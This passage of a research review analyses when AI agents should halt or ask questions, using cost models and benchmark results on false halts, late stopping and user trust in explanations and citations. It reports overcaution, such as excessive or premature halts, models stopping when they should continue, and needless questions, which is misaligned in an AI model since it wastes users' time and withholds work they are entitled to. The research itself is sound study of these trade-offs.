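The instructions helped the two models that had halted too rarely and hurt the one that already halted often. To find out why, Liu and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates a model's ability to tell when it should halt from its overall readiness to halt. *H* is the share of should-halt tasks on which a model halts, and *F* is the share of should-act tasks on which it halts. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1.

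*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

A higher *d′* means that the model distinguishes the two kinds of task better, and a lower *c* means that it halts more readily. With the strong instruction, Opus became more cautious, with *c* falling from 0.01 to −0.65, but its *d′* barely changed, from 1.73 to 1.77. It halted on 41% of the tasks it should have carried out, up from 19%, and each such halt takes up somebody's time. Gemini 3 Flash also became more cautious, but its *d′* rose from 1.49 to 1.90.

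The strong instruction probably shows the method at its best, because the researchers wrote it knowing the test's categories. The mild one is closer to what a developer might write without that knowledge. The runs with instructions also used a different provider for Opus than the original runs did, which may account for some of the change.

Specific instructions also worked better than general ones in *DRNOISE*. A general request to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two prompts that told the model to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised the score to 67 and 64, though the people who wrote them again knew what the trap was.

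Yang and colleagues got smaller improvements in tests with altered tool results. Telling six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls cut the adoption of false calculations from 40.2% to 30.4%, and of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%. The instruction barely changed accuracy when the results were correct. Telling the models to compare results with what they already knew cut the adoption of false search results slightly further, to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9% because the models also doubted good sources.

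For the seal order, the instruction "compare the contract's delivery time with any later email" would therefore probably work better than "watch for contradictions". But like a programmed check, it covers only a mismatch that somebody has foreseen.

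## The price of stopping: false halts, delay and interruptions

Every halt costs something, but a halt helps only if the agent would otherwise have gone wrong. Suppose that continuing causes a loss *L* with probability *p*, and that a halt costs *h* and always prevents the loss. Continuing then costs *pL* on average, so the agent should halt when *pL* is greater than *h*, or

*p > h/L*

Suppose a late delivery of the pump seals would cost the factory $5,000. If the user learns in time that Supplier A will be late, they can switch to Supplier B for $600 more, so the halt saves $4,400. Answering the agent takes the user 15 minutes, which costs $10 at $40 an hour. The agent should therefore ask if the chance of a late delivery is above 10/4,400, or about 0.2%, so it should ask even if it is 99% sure that A will deliver on time. If the agent were ordering paper clips, and a wrong order cost $15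 to return, the threshold would be 67%.

The agent could also avoid the risk by ordering from B without asking. If the chance of a late delivery is 30%, ordering from A costs an average of $1,500 in delays, and ordering from B costs $600 extra. Asking costs an average of $190, which is $10 for the answer plus a 30% chance of paying the $600.

Statisticians use a similar rule, the reject option, to decide when a classifier should leave a case to someone else. *Safety Sentry* (2026), which proposes sorting an agent's actions into those to execute, ask about or refuse, cites the reject option as a forerunner. The rule needs a value for *p*, and a model's own estimate may be poor, but a developer can instead measure how often the agent's warnings are right.

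### When real contradictions are rare

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks, and 50 of them contain a contradiction that would cause an error. A detector correctly halts 60% of those 50 and wrongly halts 5% of the other 950. That gives 30 useful halts and 47.5 false ones, so only about 39% of the halts are useful.

The 77.5 halts prevent 30 errors, so the detector is worth using only if an error does more harm than about 2.6 halts. This is the same threshold as before, with *p* equal to 39%.

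The calculation assumes that all 50 contradictions would have led to errors, that the user resolves every contradiction the agent raises, and that a false halt costs as much as a useful one. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Useful halts | False halts | Halts per prevented error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 47.5 | 2.6 |
| The detector catches 90% | 45 | 47.5 | 2.1 |
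| The detector wrongly flags 1% | 30 | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| The agent would have guessed right in half of the 50 | 15 | 62.5 | 5.2 |
| Only 5 tasks contain a contradiction | 3 | 49.75 | 17.6 |

The worse an error is compared with a halt, the more a developer should favor catching more contradictions over raising fewer false alarms. If an error is three times as bad as a halt, catching 90% of contradictions instead of 60% saves the equivalent of 30 halts per 1,000 tasks, and cutting the false alarm rate to 1% saves 38. If an error is 100 times as bad, the first improvement saves 1,485 and the second still saves 38.

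At these rates, an instruction that makes an agent more cautious can cause too many false halts to justify the errors it prevents. In the AGENTABSTAIN tests, the strong instruction raised Claude Opus 4.7's rate of correct halts by 14 percentage points and its rate of false halts by 22. If 50 of 1,000 tasks contained real contradictions, those increases would prevent 7 more errors and cause 209 more false halts. That is about 31 extra halts, correct and false combined, for each additional error prevented.

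Frequent false alarms also make it less safe to assume that users resolve the problems the agent raises. *Safety Sentry* cites warnings from human-factors research that many confirmation prompts lead people to trust the machine too readily and ignore alarms. If users dismiss half of the useful halts, the original detector prevents 15 errors instead of 30, or one for every 5.2 halts.

### Agents that stop too late

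Failing to halt also adds running costs, because an agent that can't finish may keep trying. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Knowing When to Stop* with ImpasseBench, a set of software repair tasks in which they deliberately broke the agent's working environment. In one case, the agent has to fix a file in a folder it has no permission to change. Obstacles like this leave less room for judgement than contradictions do, because an agent with two conflicting delivery times can still place an order, but it can't repair a file it can't write to.

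The researchers combined 102 repair tasks with twelve kinds of fault and gave each agent 80 steps. For every lasting fault, they defined in advance what evidence would show that the agent needed outside help. For the locked folder, the evidence was a refused edit followed by either a check of who owned the file or a refused attempt to change its permissions. They could then count what each agent did after it had this evidence.

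In runs where only outside help could remove the obstacle, eight models collected enough evidence 98.6% of the time, after an average of 7.5 steps. They could already end the task by reporting that they had not verified the result. The researchers then added a tool that let the models hand the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it.

| Runs that needed outside help | Without the handover tool | With it |
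| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls after the evidence was sufficient | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Ended within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Used up the whole budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |

When an agent stops at an obstacle, the calls it avoids offset a small part of the cost of stopping. If each call costs 2 cents, avoiding 21 calls saves 42 cents, while having someone answer the agent costs $10.

The benefit varied between models. Without the tool, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 often ran until it had used up its budget, and the tool cut the share of such runs by 73 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra never used up the budget even without the tool, but they stopped sooner with it. The smaller of two Qwen3-Coder models handed over in only 19.7% of the runs where it needed help.

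For that model, the researchers tried a program that detected patterns of failed attempts and reminded the agent to review what work it could still do. In a separate set of tasks, the reminders raised its rate of accepted handovers from 16.3% to 42.5%. When a handover led to a repair of the environment, the agent could resume, and its success rate on these tasks rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Its success rate on tasks without faults barely changed, going from 50.3% to 49.0% with the reminders.

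The handover tool also caused some false halts. Two of the twelve faults were temporary and disappeared on retry. The agent handed over without any repair in ten runs with such a fault, although its environment would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose repair rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7% (143 to 130 of 204 runs). The nine premature handovers could explain most of that drop, and chance may explain the rest. A developer could require one or two retries before a handover, which would add seconds when the fault is permanent.

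A handover is less useful if the recipient has to reconstruct what happened. GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as judge, rated 74.1% of 3,149 handover reports as sufficient to act on and the rest as partly sufficient. Nearly all named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% left out some of what the agent had already done or checked. Terra rated its own reports sufficient most often (92.1%) and Kimi's least often (52.7%). It was not told which model had written each report, but it may still have favoured its own style. For the seals, a good report would add that the agent has compared both prices, confirmed B's delivery time and ordered nothing.

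### Permission to stop

An agent may also continue because nobody has told it that stopping is acceptable. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 97 tasks based on industrial quality control. DMAIC stands for define, measure, analyse, improve and control, a procedure in which many analyses are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, before using a gauge's measurements, the agent has to check how much of the variation comes from the gauge itself. If the gauge accounts for more than 30%, the agent should stop or take another permitted route. The benchmark includes versions of the same step in which the check succeeds and others in which it fails.

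With ordinary instructions, 13 models chose correctly 92% of the time when the check succeeded and 19% of the time when it failed. Under the strict scoring, running a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts read a sample of reports from 11 of the models and estimated that agents relied on invalid evidence in 47% of cases where the check failed (uncertainty range 31% to 61%).

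Peng and colleagues then told the agents that a justified stop counted as completing the task and that an invalid continuation earned no credit. The table shows results for some of the models with and without these instructions. Switching to another permitted route counts as a correct stop.

| Model | Correct stops | Correct continuations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% → 79% | 82% → 67% |
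| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% → 44% | 81% → 81% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21% → 29% | 82% → 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% → 25% | 82% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 23% → 23% | 79% → 77% |

With permission to stop, GPT-6 Astra made about 29 more correct stops but 37 fewer correct continuations. Stopping was right at 52 of the test's 300 decisions, or about one in six. If it were right at only one in 20, the same rates of change over 1,000 decisions would give 28 more correct stops and about 143 fewer correct continuations, or about five continuations lost for each stop gained. Claude Fable 5.1 gained fewer correct stops but lost no correct continuations, so the permission did not reduce its accuracy. Every model except GPT-6 Astra still stopped correctly less than half of the time.

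A second experiment, with GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-v4-pro, replaced general permission to stop with stated rules for each check. The rules raised DeepSeek's correct stops by 25 points to 44% and left its correct continuations almost unchanged. For Astra, they lowered correct continuations by 42 points, with no clear gain in correct stops. Adding automatic reminders gave DeepSeek another five points, which may be chance. The same wording can therefore help one model and make another stop when it should continue, so a developer who switches models should measure both rates again.

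Three OpenAI models did much better on 16 genetics tasks, where the instructions spelled out the protocol. Together they stopped correctly in 62 of 72 cases and continued correctly in 288 of 306. Agents can therefore do both well, but the instructions, the subject and the placement of the checks all differed from the industrial tasks, so it isn't clear which of these differences explains the better results.

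### What a question costs the person who answers

The cost *h* depends on how clear and necessary the questions are, as well as how many there are. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) counts each question as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is unnecessary. A clear question that only the user can answer might count as 1.3 units, while a muddled one about something in the files might count as 2.5.

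To test the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher score on the measure more tiring 75% of the time. Most of this agreement came from whether the questions were necessary. Question length predicted which conversation was more tiring hardly better than chance, so shortening a necessary question probably helps the user less than removing an unnecessary one.

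The researchers then limited how many questions eight models could ask in simulated customer-service tasks. Without a limit, agents asked 2.84 questions per conversation on average.

| Limit | Attention cost saved | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column overstates how well the limits perform. Agents that could ask freely scored about 49 points out of 100, but agents that never asked scored about 35, so asking added only about 14 points. A limit of one question lost half of that gain. Questions beyond a limit of three added 1.8 points for each unit of attention, so a user who would give up about two points to avoid one unit would do better with a limit of three.

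A hard limit on questions worked better than an instruction to ask sparingly, which reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16%. When the agent, in addition to having the limit, checked each question against a record of the user's earlier answers, that demand fell by another 13%, with little loss of reward. Models also differ in how well they ask. On telephone support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

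A hard limit on questions would be risky for the purchasing agent. In this study, an agent that had used up its questions went ahead without an answer. A purchasing agent that did the same could place a wrong order that nobody can cancel. Zhang and colleagues exempted from the limit any confirmations that the company's policy required, and a developer could also exempt halts before irreversible actions.

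More questions can also make an agent perform worse. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a second model that asked the customer questions when a tool call revealed missing information. As they raised the maximum number of questions, the success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that unnecessary exchanges clutter the agent's context and distract it. When they trained the questioning model to ask only what would narrow down the customer's goal, it asked 1.3 questions per task instead of 4.2, and the success rate rose from 14.9% to 17.8%. The models in this experiment were small, and stronger ones may cope better with long conversations. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the extra questions still improved results slightly on average.

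### Telling the agent that the user is busy

Some developers may prefer to describe the user's situation and let the agent judge what is worth asking. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach after deleting information from task instructions. The researchers did 300 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with each description of the user, and a simulated user supplied the missing details on request. Without asking any questions, the agent completed an average of 39.3% of the steps that the test checked.

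| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy executive, not to be disturbed over details | 124 | 16.7 |

When the prompt described the user as a busy executive, the agent asked 62 fewer questions than it did with no description, and it completed less, scoring 6.6 points lower. The questions it dropped had therefore been almost as productive as the ones it still asked. Describing the user as waiting led the agent to ask 80 more questions but raised its score by only 2.3 points. For this model, leaving the user's availability out of the prompt was a reasonable compromise. Newer models may ask more or fewer questions by default, so the choice is worth testing again on them.

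A question also helps only if the user gives a useful answer. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operated computers for simulated users who had left out some requirements. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% concerned something the user had omitted. Another 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Of the answers, 9% conflicted with the task, and the average score was 0.14 in those cases and 0.29 in the others. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed.

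To allow for this, the agent should halt when *p* exceeds *h*/(*rL*), where *r* is the probability that an answer prevents the loss. For the seals, a user who knows nothing about Supplier A's deliveries may pick the wrong figure, so offering to ask A for written confirmation is more useful than asking the user to choose between 10 and 14 days.

### Asking early or late

An agent that asks late may already have done work that the answer makes useless. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by withholding one piece of information from the instructions and supplying it at a fixed point in the run. The table gives the share of tasks in one set, MCP-Atlas, that agents solved at least once in three attempts. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know what to produce, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data or file to use.

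| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal became much less helpful between 10% and 30% of the way through a task. Information about inputs helped less at first, but its benefit faded more slowly. The researchers conclude that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their software repair results contradict this. Agents that started without the goal solved 71% of those tasks when they learned it 90% of the way through, compared with 46% when they never learned it. The table also covers only 18 combinations of model and task for goals and 28 for inputs.

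Wasted work grew more consistently the later the agent received the missing information. On a set of office tasks, none of the agent's earlier actions were wasted when the information came 10% of the way through, but 21.7% were wasted when it came 90% of the way through. This measure counts as wasted every action that agents with full instructions did not take, so it overstates the waste if some of those actions were useful exploration.

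Agents often ask later than this suggests they should. In 300 sessions on the office tasks, where the models could ask at any time, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. Newer models have since replaced all three. Still, an agent that reads the contract and the email before it prepares the order can ask about the delivery time without having to redo any work.

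### Several agents waiting for one person

When an agent stops to ask a question, the wait can do far more harm than the time the user spends answering. The factory needs its seals in 12 days and Supplier B delivers in 9, so the purchasing agent can wait three days for an answer with little harm. After that, Supplier B will also be late, and the halt no longer prevents the loss. This halt is nearly useless if the user checks messages only once a week, even if the answer is short.

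The wait grows when several agents need the same person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search their files for a missing requirement, ask a shared manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. In their model, an agent that has already asked and has no other work should keep searching while the manager is unavailable if

*q (η + w/a) > c*

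Here *q* is the chance that the next search succeeds, *η* is the cost of the manager's answer, *w* is the cost of each period of delay, *a* is the chance that the manager is available in a given period, and *c* is the cost of a search. Suppose an answer costs $10, each hour of delay costs $2, and the manager is available one hour in four, so the average wait is four hours. A successful search then saves $18, and a 50-cent search is worthwhile whenever its chance of success exceeds 2.8%.

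It can be better for an agent to ask a question sooner when it has other work to do. An agent that can only wait for a reply may do better to search for the answer first, so that it doesn't interrupt the manager unnecessarily. But if it still has to calculate shipping costs, it can ask at once and do the calculations while it waits, so it loses less time. An agent that asks more often may therefore be using the manager's time well, especially if it can withdraw a question when it finds the answer itself.

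When several agents are waiting for answers, the best order for the manager to answer them depends on all their tasks. Wang and colleagues give an example with an urgent task whose answer is probably in the files and a less urgent one whose answer probably isn't. If these are the only two, the manager should answer the urgent question first. If a third task needs an answer that only the manager can give, the manager should start with the less urgent question, because the agent on the urgent task will probably find its own answer, leaving the manager free to answer the third.

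Their method for coordinating the agents estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three simple rules, such as always asking about the most important task first. They also tried it with AI agents that had to choose a supplier without knowing the longest acceptable delivery time. When the manager was rarely available and searching was expensive, the method cost 11.2% less on average than one that ignored the other agents' needs, but there were only ten cases and the results varied widely.

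The model leaves out an important option, acting on a guess, and its agents receive only correct answers. It can therefore help a developer decide whether an agent should search or ask, but the choice between halting and going ahead still depends on *p*, *h* and *L*.

### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Records of real use come mostly from programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that developers had agreed to share, about 69% of them with Anthropic's Claude Code. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its work in 45.7%, usually by correcting it or reporting a failure. Asking first might have prevented some of these corrections, but the study doesn't show how many.

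Anthropic's own analysis suggests that Claude asks more questions on difficult work. The analysis covers 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, according to a figure caption reproduced by MarketNews. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, the software company Cosmic reports. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since the 16.4% figure covers only the hardest goals.

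Neither set of figures shows how many of the stops were false halts. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* reports that Claude's most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. The agent could have picked one and carried on if either would have worked, but a short question may have saved hours of rework if the user had a strong preference.

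## Length, time and satisfaction: how users rate reasons and sources

People usually rate an answer higher when it comes with reasons and links, even if the answer is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied explanations, sources and contradictions together, and recorded what people thought of each answer and whether they accepted it.

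The study began with 16 people who thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and in 9 of those the participant submitted the same wrong answer. Participants judged the replies largely by how well ChatGPT explained its answer, whether it contradicted itself and whether it gave sources.

A larger online experiment then tested these features on 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Every question had two possible answers and came with a reply from a fictional assistant named Theta. Some replies gave only the answer, and others added a one-paragraph explanation, three links, or both. Theta was right half the time, but participants didn't know this. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each reply justified its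 answer.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Theta was right* | | | | |
| Rated quality of justification | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Would ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
| Agreed with Theta | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Minutes spent | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| *Theta was wrong* | | | | |
| Rated quality of justification | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
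| Would ask a follow-up question | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |
| Agreed with Theta | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Minutes spent | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

When no sources were given, participants rated explanations of wrong answers about as highly as explanations of correct ones (5.51 and 5.52), so a developer could not use these ratings alone to tell which explanations supported a false answer. Explanations also reduced participants' desire to ask a follow-up question by more than half. This saves time when the answer is right, but when it is wrong, a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake.

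Explanations raised agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%, and sources lowered it to 68.2%. The rise is only about 14 of the 308 people, which on its own could be chance, but agreement with correct answers also rose, by 11 points. People seem more likely to agree with an answer when it is explained, whether it is right or wrong. Agreement with wrong answers was high in every format partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a test group answered correctly.

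The explanation in the Brazil example has about 80 words and takes 20 seconds to read. On average, participants spent only 2 seconds longer on correct answers when they came with explanations and 10 seconds longer on wrong ones, so many probably skimmed the explanations or did less thinking of their own. Sources added 11 seconds for correct answers and 30 for wrong ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra time went into resolving conflicts between Theta's answer and its sources.

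The best format depends on how often the assistant is right. If *a* is the assistant's accuracy, *C* the share of people who answer correctly when it is right, and *W* the share who answer correctly when it is wrong, then

*share of correct final answers = a·C + (1 − a)·W*

At Theta's accuracy of 50%, people are right 52.6% of the time when they see only sources and 51.5% when they also see an explanation. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, they would be right 69.2% of the time with sources alone and 74.2% with both. The two formats would give the same result at an assistant accuracy of about 57%. These projections assume that people would react to a better assistant as they did to Theta. If they did, their main error with the 90% assistant would be rejecting correct answers, since accepting every answer would make them right 90% of the time.

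### Contradictions in plain view

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the replies that contradicted themselves and 83.3% of the consistent ones.

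Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in text that ChatGPT had written rather than planting them, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways that also affected agreement. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also make people reject a correct answer.

Seven in ten participants accepted the wrong answer even though the contradiction was in the same short paragraph as the claim. If the purchasing agent printed both delivery times, 10 days and 14 days, and ordered from Supplier A anyway, many users would probably not object, so displaying a mismatch can't replace stopping.

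### Links that few people open

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened one for every question that came with sources. So most of the people who rated replies with links more highly had not read the linked sources.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. Across all questions with sources, those who opened one spent 2.11 minutes, compared with 1.08 for those who didn't, which adds about 69 cents at $40 an hour. More careful people may have been more likely to open sources, so opening a source may not account for all of the difference in accuracy.

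People seem to check sources more when someone is watching. In the think-aloud study, participants checked sources in 63.8% of the cases that offered them, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. A company that tests its agent by watching a few users may therefore overestimate how often customers will check citations.

Surveys can also overstate how much users verify answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, of whom only 39 reported never verifying an answer. This doesn't strictly conflict with Kim and colleagues' result, because people can verify an answer by searching elsewhere, which Kim and colleagues asked their participants not to do. But people who check only occasionally still leave most answers unchecked. One of Warren and colleagues' eight interviewees said she would click on a source but, if rushed, probably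 wouldn't do the extra work of checking it.

More citations also make an answer more popular, even when they are irrelevant. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes from people who compared answers by two anonymous models with web search. They estimated a coefficient, *β*, for each feature of an answer. If two answers are otherwise equally appealing, the one that leads by one unit of the feature, on a normalised scale, wins with probability

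*1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)*

The coefficient for the number of citations was *β* = 0.209, which raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 55%. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model compared the cited pages with the claims. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported their claims and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Each raises the chance of winning to about 57%.

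These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to users for another reason, such as covering more of the topic. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also cites experimental evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the claims. The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Audits of deployed systems have found many citations that don't support the claims they're attached to, and such citations may not reduce agreement with wrong answers at all.

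### Why longer answers win votes

Miroyan and colleagues found an even stronger preference for length, with a coefficient of 0.334, or a 58% chance of winning. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (*Worth the Wait?*, 2026) found a similar preference on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Their estimate implies that doubling an answer's length raises its chance of winning by about 10 percentage points.

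This preference is partly reasonable, because a longer answer can contain more of what the user needs. But people also use length and detail as signs of quality when they can't judge the content. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favoured longer, more detailed explanations.

If people choose longer answers slightly too often, training can teach a language model to write more than it needs to. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would choose, and then train the language model to score well on it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites evidence that reward models and language models used as judges both favour longer answers. It also cites a finding that models sometimes write more when they are uncertain.

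The preference for longer answers is weaker for factual lookups, where Miroyan and colleagues' coefficient was 0.156, less than half of the overall figure. A user who asks the purchasing agent for Supplier B's price probably wants one number and a reference to the price list, while a choice between suppliers may justify a paragraph.

### When length becomes a burden

*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that, in one set of tutoring conversations, each additional 100 words in the AI's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next message. If 60% of students would otherwise have shown understanding, 20% lower odds would reduce that to about 55%. Harder problems may have produced both longer replies and more confusion, so the result doesn't show that shorter replies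 would have helped. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding even after the researchers accounted for length, so the content of a reply may matter more than its length.

People also differ in how much explanation they want. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a music recommender that let users open a chart explaining each song. The chart made people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking more confident in their playlists, but made people who do enjoy it less confident. Overall, trust and satisfaction did not change. In the same paper, beginners who got laptop advice from a chatbot thought they learned more when it gave a one-sentence explanation of every technical term. For the factory's agent, an optional explanation may therefore suit a mixed group of users better than a compulsory one.

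Long answers also take longer to arrive. Chen and colleagues used slowdowns caused by heavy traffic on some days to separate the effect of waiting from that of length. In 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, doubling the wait lowered the chance that a user asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%. Among the fastest 80% of conversations, with typical waits of 10 to 40 seconds, waiting made almost no difference. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, the rate of second questions was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth. So the 15 seconds that a 1,200-token reasoning trace can add may matter little for a quick answer, but more for one that already takes a minute.

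Slower answers did not get detectably more or fewer votes. A vote between two answers can't measure the effect of a delay they share, so a developer who relies on votes will see that users like longer answers but not that impatient users ask fewer questions. A drop in follow-up questions is also hard to interpret, because it can mean either satisfaction or impatience. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, fewer people wanted to ask a follow-up question after a reply they rated highly, while on compar:IA fewer people asked one after a long wait.

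Ratings also depend on how the text appears on the screen. To save money, compar:IA sometimes replayed a stored answer, which appeared almost at once, instead of having the model write a new one. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that visitors had judged in both forms. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared as the model wrote them and 29% when they appeared almost at once. Voters were also more likely to call the replayed texts superficial or incorrect.

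Visitors may give credit for work they can see, or they may find gradually appearing text easier to follow. The study doesn't show which, and many of the repeated prompts were short questions, such as the capital of France. Still, developers testing whether users like an agent's explanations have a reason to show both versions at the same pace, because a difference in ratings may otherwise come from the display rather than the explanations.

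### Telling a model to be brief

Developers can ask for short answers to save time, but this can make the answers worse. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions that included false premises taken from satire and misleading posts. One asked which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if a particular party won the elections. Instructions such as "Answer the question briefly" significantly weakened resistance to misinformation in 11 of the models, by up to 20%.

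Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave out the nuance or justification a model needs to reject a false claim. Someone might ask the purchasing agent, "When will Supplier A's seals arrive, given that they take 10 days?" The shortest reply is a date, but a better one adds a sentence saying that the contract allows 14 days.

All 17 models are now old. Giskard (2025), the company behind the test, reported in December that newer models were no better at resisting hallucination (presenting false content as true) than models from a year and a half earlier. That comparison did not retest the effect of brevity, so the size of that effect in current models is unknown.

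A brevity instruction also caused problems in a deployed agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an April 2026 instruction that limited Claude Code to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final responses, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After users complained about quality, Anthropic ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after introducing it.

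A 3% drop on one evaluation is small, and other changes to the prompt contributed to the decline in coding quality. But a developer could easily miss a loss of this size, as Anthropic did at first. The agent may also reread the text between tool calls as working notes, so cutting that text could remove notes the agent uses as well as commentary for the user.

Users of the same product who chose to give feedback preferred better results to shorter waits. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because some users were waiting so long that the program appeared frozen. It reversed the change about a month later, after users said they would rather have higher intelligence by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks. Most users, however, had kept the lower default.

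There is also some evidence that brevity can improve accuracy. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that small models did better than large ones on 115 of 1,485 problems. He then limited the models to fewer than 50 words on mathematical problems and fewer than 10 on reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy on the 115 problems rose by 26.3 points, from 40.2%.

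Hakim's choice of problems probably exaggerates this gain. If a researcher picks questions because a model got them wrong and then rewords the prompt, some answers will come out right by luck. The same effect would lower the small models' scores, since they had done unusually well on these problems, and their scores did fall by 3.1 points. Even if the whole gain were real, it would raise the large models' average over all 1,485 problems by only about 2 points, provided the limit did not lower their scores on the other 1,370. On reading comprehension, the limit did not narrow the gap between large and small models, perhaps because combining several sentences takes more words.

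Training a model to write less may do less harm than instructing it to. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that selecting the training data for a model for images and text made it more concise. Almost all of the reduction came from shorter answers rather than more refusals, and the model remained competitive with similar models. The result doesn't cover agents, but it suggests that the harm comes from cutting text the model still needs, not from brevity itself.

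### Labels for confidence and doubt

A confidence label takes less of the user's time than an explanation, but users may believe the label even when it is wrong. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage, a speech bubble stating the confidence, source icons, source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or no indication of confidence or sources. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

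Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of wrong answers at 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart. Answers marked as high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. These labels were arbitrary, but they changed ratings about as much as the correctness of the answer did. No format made answers seem clearly more accurate than the others did.

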